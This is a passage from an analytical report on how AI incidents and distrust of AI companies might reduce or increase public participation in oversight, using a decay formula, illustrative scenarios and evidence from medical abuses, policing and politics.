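The clearest sign that distrust of AI can mobilise people comes from politics. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that candidates from both parties in the American midterm elections of November 2026 campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that people blamed on data centres. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, concludes that AI probably swung few votes except in some local races and ballot measures, but that campaign groups favouring AI safety did well and the industry's groups did badly.

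Voting suits people who distrust AI companies, because it is secret and the companies do not count the ballots. A ballot measure also lets them decide a question without relying on a politician to keep a promise. But many people vote anyway, so the election does not show that AI brought anyone to the polls. The main issues were jobs, bills and children, and an accident such as the break-in at Hugging Face probably had little effect on turnout.

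In a smaller campaign, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement on 18 November that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about. The signatories included safety researchers and people who want AI to develop faster, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

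The organisers' complaints included Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause, which they evidently regard as a broken promise. Deceived players in the repeated money game mostly withdrew, but the signatories spoke up, perhaps because signing takes a few minutes and the signature goes to an organiser they trust. Many of them are also prominent people who are used to being heard, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what an ordinary user would do.

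### How distrust affects each form

The table applies this evidence to AI. Its entries are judgements, since the evidence comes from other fields.

| Form | Whom participants have to trust | Likely effect of distrusting the AI company | Who is likely to drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports and complaints to the company | The company | Fewer | Users who can easily switch |
| Reports and complaints to a public office | The office | More, if it seems independent | People who think it is powerless, and employees who fear for their jobs |
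| Consultations | Officials | Probably more | People who think the decision is already made |
| Citizens' panels | The organisers | Little change | People with less schooling or no interest in politics |
| Data for audits | The auditor | Fewer, unless the auditor is clearly separate | People worried about privacy |
| Votes, petitions and lawsuits | Election officials, organisers or courts | More | People who distrust the state as well |

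People who distrust only the AI company can still turn to the regulator or the courts. Those who distrust all three have few ways to act on their distrust and are the most likely to be missing from every kind of record. After a government scandal such as Robodebt, many victims may be in this position, because the state ran the system and also appoints the people who hear complaints about it.

Who drops out also affects what overseers learn. People with a grievance are more likely to complain, so complaints make a system seem to fail more often than it does. Audits that rely on volunteers' data may make failures seem rarer than they are, because the people a system has harmed may be the least willing to share their data. The English patients who barred the use of their health records show how quickly people can withdraw data.

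Suppose that a lender's algorithm wrongly rejects 10 percent of applicants, and that these applicants are half as likely as the others to give an auditor their files. The share of wrong rejections in the auditor's sample is then

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.5}{0.10 \times 0.5 + 0.90} = 0.053$$

The auditor would report an error rate of about 5 percent, half the true rate, even with a correct analysis. An auditor with legal access to all the lender's files would avoid this problem because the sample would no longer depend on whom the applicants trust.

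## An estimate for AI incidents

Nobody has measured how many people stop or start reporting failures, answering consultations or joining panels after an AI incident. Evidence from other fields allows a rough calculation of what might happen, but some of the inputs are guesses.

Most published forecasts address other questions. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The same experts gave even odds that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On public concern, 96 forecasters in Metaculus' *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology* expected 11.7 percent of Americans to name AI or technology as the country's most important problem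 in January 2028. But people who name a problem in a poll may never file a complaint about it.

### Withdrawal and mobilisation in one formula

An incident may drive some people away from oversight and bring others in. If both effects fade at a steady rate, participation after $t$ years is

$$P(t) = P_0\left[1 - L \times 2^{-t/h} + M \times 2^{-t/g}\right]$$

$P_0$ is participation before the incident. $L$ is the share of it lost because people withdraw, and $h$ is the half-life of that loss. $M$ is the share gained because the incident mobilises people, and $g$ is the half-life of that gain.

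Suppose that 5 in every 100 people accept an invitation to a citizens' panel on AI, a typical rate for such panels. Suppose also that an incident drives away a quarter of them and draws in a tenth as many new people, and that the loss halves every five years and the gain halves every year.

| Years after the incident | Lost to withdrawal | Gained by mobilisation | Acceptances per 100 invitations |
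|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 10% | 4.25 |
| 1 | 21.8% | 5% | 4.16 |
| 5 | 12.5% | 0.3% | 4.39 |
| 10 | 6.3% | 0.01% | 4.69 |

Participation keeps falling for about 15 months because the new people lose interest faster than the others come back. This happens whenever $M/g$ is greater than $L/h$. An organiser who checked the figures only in the first weeks would underestimate the damage.

Calls to the police provide some evidence for this pattern. Ang and colleagues found that the drop in 911 calls relative to gunshots outlasted the protests over George Floyd's murder. In Milwaukee, calls from white neighbourhoods spiked after the Frank Jude story, according to Seligman, a visiting fellow at Marquette University Law School, but she is describing the study that depends heavily on a single week of data.

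Adding up the losses over all future years gives

$$\text{total loss} = \frac{L\,h - M\,g}{\ln 2}$$

In the illustration, the lost participation equals 1.66 years of normal participation, as if nobody had accepted an invitation for 20 months. For mobilisation to cancel this loss, $M$ would have to be 1.25, meaning that acceptances would double right after the incident.

The formula doesn't account for people who never return. If some people never do, the total loss has no limit. It also leaves out changes in participation that may be happening anyway, as attitudes toward AI were already changing before the break-in, so $P_0$ is better understood as what participation would have been without the incident.

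### Why medical figures do not transfer directly

The Tuskegee estimate does not justify setting $L$ at 0.25. Older Black men made 20 to 30 percent fewer visits to doctors than expected for each 680 kilometres or so closer they lived to Tuskegee, which is not the loss in a whole population. The Central African estimates are likewise for 15 years of visits by the injection teams. AI incidents have no obvious equivalent of distance from Tuskegee or years of visits, and a national average would also have to include people who never heard the news.

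In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) prefer to state what must be true for a result to apply elsewhere. They complain that researchers usually list what might go wrong instead, because "threats are safer to cite than assumptions". *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* (2024) reports that Egami and Hartman sort such conditions by population, treatment, outcome and context. Medicine and AI differ in all four respects.

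This estimate treats the harm itself as the cause of distrust, so the medical figures would apply only if people reacted as strongly to a lost benefit or a leaked file as to a forced injection. Most AI incidents hurt nobody physically, so $L$ is probably smaller than in the medical cases. An AI incident that killed people could be an exception.

Medical abuses often singled out a group, such as Black men in Alabama or women in Greenland, whose relatives could easily imagine themselves in the victims' place. The users of a faulty chatbot may have nothing else in common, so their children are less likely to grow up with the story, which should shorten $h$. But some AI incidents do single out a group, as the Dutch benefits algorithm did with foreigners.

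The state forced or pressured many of the medical victims, and it often went on running the clinics afterwards. Robodebt's victims also still had to deal with the Australian government, but a chatbot user can usually switch to a rival.

The difference in outcome may be the most serious. The medical studies measure whether people use a service, while the formula is about whether they help to check one. Distrust that makes people less likely to use a service could make them more likely to help check it. A woman who avoids a hospital may be especially willing to testify against it, as some Greenlandic women were.

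More studies of medical abuse would not necessarily separate the effects of these differences. *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity* (Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong, 2026) shows why with a simple example, adapted here with invented numbers. Suppose participation falls by 30 percent after abuses that involve both bodily harm and state coercion, and does not fall where there is neither. If the two effects add up, they total 30 percent, but the data can't show how much each contributes. Even assuming that neither effect raises participation, the loss after a scandal like Robodebt, which involved coercion but no direct bodily harm, could be anywhere from 0 to 30 percent.

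Boyarsky and colleagues recommend adding assumptions one at a time and reporting how each changes the range of possible answers. They tried this on experiments with small loans in seven countries, predicting the result in one country from the other six. For Bosnia, two mild assumptions left a range 4,389.5 revenue units wide. Adding a third, that no combination of lending terms matters more than any single term, narrowed the range to between 37.1 and 127.3, which included the actual estimate of 79.8. For Morocco, where lending conditions were less like those of the other countries, the same assumptions left it unclear whether the loans raised or lowered revenue. AI surely differs more from colonial medicine than lending in Morocco differs from lending in Bosnia.

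Economists have also checked how well a value measured at one site predicts the value at another. *Measurement, generalization, and publication* reports errors ranging from a few percentage points to 100 percent or more, with smaller errors when the sites are alike. A 100 percent error would turn an $L$ of 0.20 into zero or 0.40.

Transferring an explanation may be safer than transferring a number. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *The Generalizability Puzzle* describes a Kenyan programme that told teenagers that older men were more likely to have HIV. Pregnancies by older men fell by more than 60 percent, and Rwanda's government wanted to know if the programme would work there. A two-week survey found that most Rwandan girls already knew that older men were riskier, but greatly overestimated how many men of any age were infected. Learning the true rates might have made them less careful,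 so the researchers advised against the programme.

A similar survey could quickly check the conditions for AI. If hardly anyone knows where to report an AI failure, an incident can't reduce reports much. If people think the office that receives reports belongs to the industry, distrust of the company will probably spread to the office.

### Three scenarios

In every scenario, $P_0$ is fixed at 5 acceptances per 100 invitations, and the public partly associates the panel with the company at fault, perhaps because the company pays for it. The lower values of $L$ are more plausible for a clearly independent panel. In the last scenario, a company has one technical failure a year for five years, and each loss or gain adds to what remains of the earlier ones. The table gives a central value for each input, with its range in brackets.

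| Input | Admitted technical failure | Concealed integrity violation | Repeated failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L$ | 0.05 (0 to 0.15) | 0.20 (0.05 to 0.40) | 0.05 each time (0 to 0.15) |
| $h$, years | 1 (0.25 to 3) | 5 (2 to 13) | 2 (1 to 5) |
| $M$ | 0.02 (0 to 0.05) | 0.05 (0 to 0.10) | 0.02 at first (0 to 0.05), halving each time |
| $g$, years | 0.5 (0.25 to 1) | 1 (0.25 to 2) | 0.5 (0.25 to 1) |

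**Withdrawal.** For an admitted failure, the range of $L$ starts at zero because calls to the police hardly changed after most brutality cases. It ends just below the 17 percent loss in the original Milwaukee study. The central value matches the low end of Uber's loss from customers after a very late trip. In Milwaukee, calls stayed down for over a year by the original estimate and a few months by the later one, and the Danish vaccine scare had a half-life of two to three years, so $h$ should be short.

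Deception should make both inputs larger. The upper limit for $L$ comes from the repeated money game, where the fitted curve implied that 42 percent fewer people would eventually trust a partner who had lied. The lower limit allows for the many people who will not hear of the scandal, and 0.20 is simply a value near the middle. The range for $h$ runs from the recovery time after the vaccine scares to the rough minimum for Central Africa. That minimum could still be too short for a scandal whose memory families pass on, but most AI incidents are unlikely to be like that.

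With repeated failures, each new one breaks the promise that followed the last, so $h$ is longer than for a single failure.

**Mobilisation.** The evidence for $M$ is weaker. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that most people in its focus groups had not heard of the Hugging Face break-in, and that the story made warnings about future AI risks much more persuasive. However, the firm changed other parts of its message at the same time, and it did not measure whether anyone acted on what they heard.

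The Austrian council on Marlene Engelhorn's inheritance allows a rough conversion from opinion to action. People unhappy with how wealth is distributed made up about 87 percent of registrants and 75 percent of the population, so they registered at 0.87/0.75, or 1.16, times the average rate, and the others at 0.13/0.25, or 0.52 times. If an incident makes a further share $s$ of the public dissatisfied, and they behave like people who were dissatisfied already, then

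$$M = (1.16 - 0.52)\,s = 0.64\,s$$

The share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose by 11 points in the year before the break-in, which would give an $M$ of 0.07. Around the break-in, the polls are consistent with a rise of at most 2 points, or an $M$ of about 0.01. A single incident would have to raise the share by 16 points to give an $M$ of 0.10.

Some writers on AI risk would object to estimates based on past events. *Warning Shots* argues that earlier disasters are a poor guide because AI could kill everyone, including politicians, who will want to act if they understand this. That could well change what governments do, but it is less clear that it would persuade enough people to join citizens' panels. *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry* argues, more pessimistically, that an incident mobilises people only if someone has already taught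 them what it means.

In the last scenario, $M$ halves each time because people may get used to failures. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* calls this "frog boiling" and gives the example of robots in war and policing, where each step has caused little more than regional outrage. The halving rate and every value of $g$ are assumptions. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) codes petitions, protests and other public outcry after AI incidents, but leaves out private complaints, which are a large part of oversight.

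These inputs give the following results. The brackets show the results if all inputs took their best values or all took their worst, which is unlikely.

| Scenario | Acceptances per 100 just after the (last) incident | Five years later | Total loss, in years of normal participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted technical failure | 4.85 (4.25 to 5.25) | 4.99 (4.76 to 5.01) | 0.06 (−0.07 to 0.65) |
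| Concealed integrity violation | 4.25 (3.00 to 5.25) | 4.51 (3.47 to 5.04) | 1.37 (−0.14 to 7.50) |
| Repeated failures | 4.31 (2.10 to 5.08) | 4.88 (3.55 to 5.00) | 0.69 (−0.14 to 5.41) |

The estimated loss of participation is about three weeks' worth after a single admitted failure and more than 16 months' worth after a concealed violation. Five failures lead to twelve times the loss from one, mostly because there are five times as many failures and people take twice as long to come back. The worst case for repeated failures probably overstates the loss, since a person who has already withdrawn can't withdraw again. All three ranges include a small gain, so the calculation does not establish that participation would fall.

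The central losses are also modest in practice. An organiser normally has to invite 2,000 people to get 100 acceptances, and about 2,350 after a concealed violation. Sending more letters can make up the numbers, but the panel may still lack the people who distrust it most. A regulator that waits for incident reports can't make up the numbers by sending more invitations.

### Which input matters most

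The next table changes one input at a time in the concealed-violation scenario and keeps the others at their central values.

| Input changed | Total loss at the low value | Total loss at the high value | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h$, from 2 to 13 years | 0.50 | 3.68 | 3.17 |
| $L$, from 0.05 to 0.40 | 0.29 | 2.81 | 2.52 |
| $M$, from 0 to 0.10 | 1.44 | 1.30 | 0.14 |
| $g$, from 0.25 to 2 years | 1.42 | 1.30 | 0.13 |

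The half-life of withdrawal, $h$, makes the most difference here, followed closely by the initial size of the withdrawal. A 10 percent change in either would have the same effect, so $h$ ranks first only because its range extends further above the central value. In the other two scenarios, $L$ matters more.

Mobilisation makes little difference to the total because it fades quickly. It matters more at the start, when $h$ and $g$ have no effect yet. Raising $M$ from 0 to 0.10 increases acceptances just after the incident from 4.0 to 4.5. An investigator who needs witnesses in the first month should therefore care about $M$. A regulator planning for the next decade would learn more from a good estimate of $h$, which it could get by sending the same invitation to a new random sample every year after an incident.

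### What repairs might change

A repair could keep some people from withdrawing or bring others back sooner. None of the studies in the table tested whether a repair affects participation in AI oversight, so that effect is an assumption in every row.

| Repair | Input it might change | What researchers have tested | What else is an assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apology for a technical failure | $L$ | It raised students' ratings of the accountant, but did not clearly raise Uber customers' spending | That victims react like onlookers |
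| Compensation | $L$ | Uber's coupon recovered perhaps 15 to 30 percent of the lost spending | That it works for more serious harms |
| Voluntary inspections | $L$ | They restored nearly all of students' lost trust in a restaurant chain's motives | That the effect outlasts one session |
| A promise that the company keeps | $h$ | It sped up recovery in the money game, but did much less after lies | That the public can see the company keeping it |
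| First contact through someone people trust | $h$ | Black men in Oakland accepted more tests from Black doctors | That one contact leads to others |
| An independent office for reports | $L$ and $h$ | No direct test | That people believe it is independent and can act |

In the concealed-violation scenario, halving either $L$ or $h$ reduces the total loss from 1.37 to 0.65 years of participation. Halving $L$ requires a response within days, or an office that people trusted before the scandal broke. Work on $h$ can begin later, but the total loss rises to 0.82 years if the repair that halves $h$ starts two years after the disclosure.

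A company with repeated failures can also reduce the loss by preventing further ones. Preventing the last two of the five failures would lower the total from 0.69 to 0.41, even if the company won back no one who had left.
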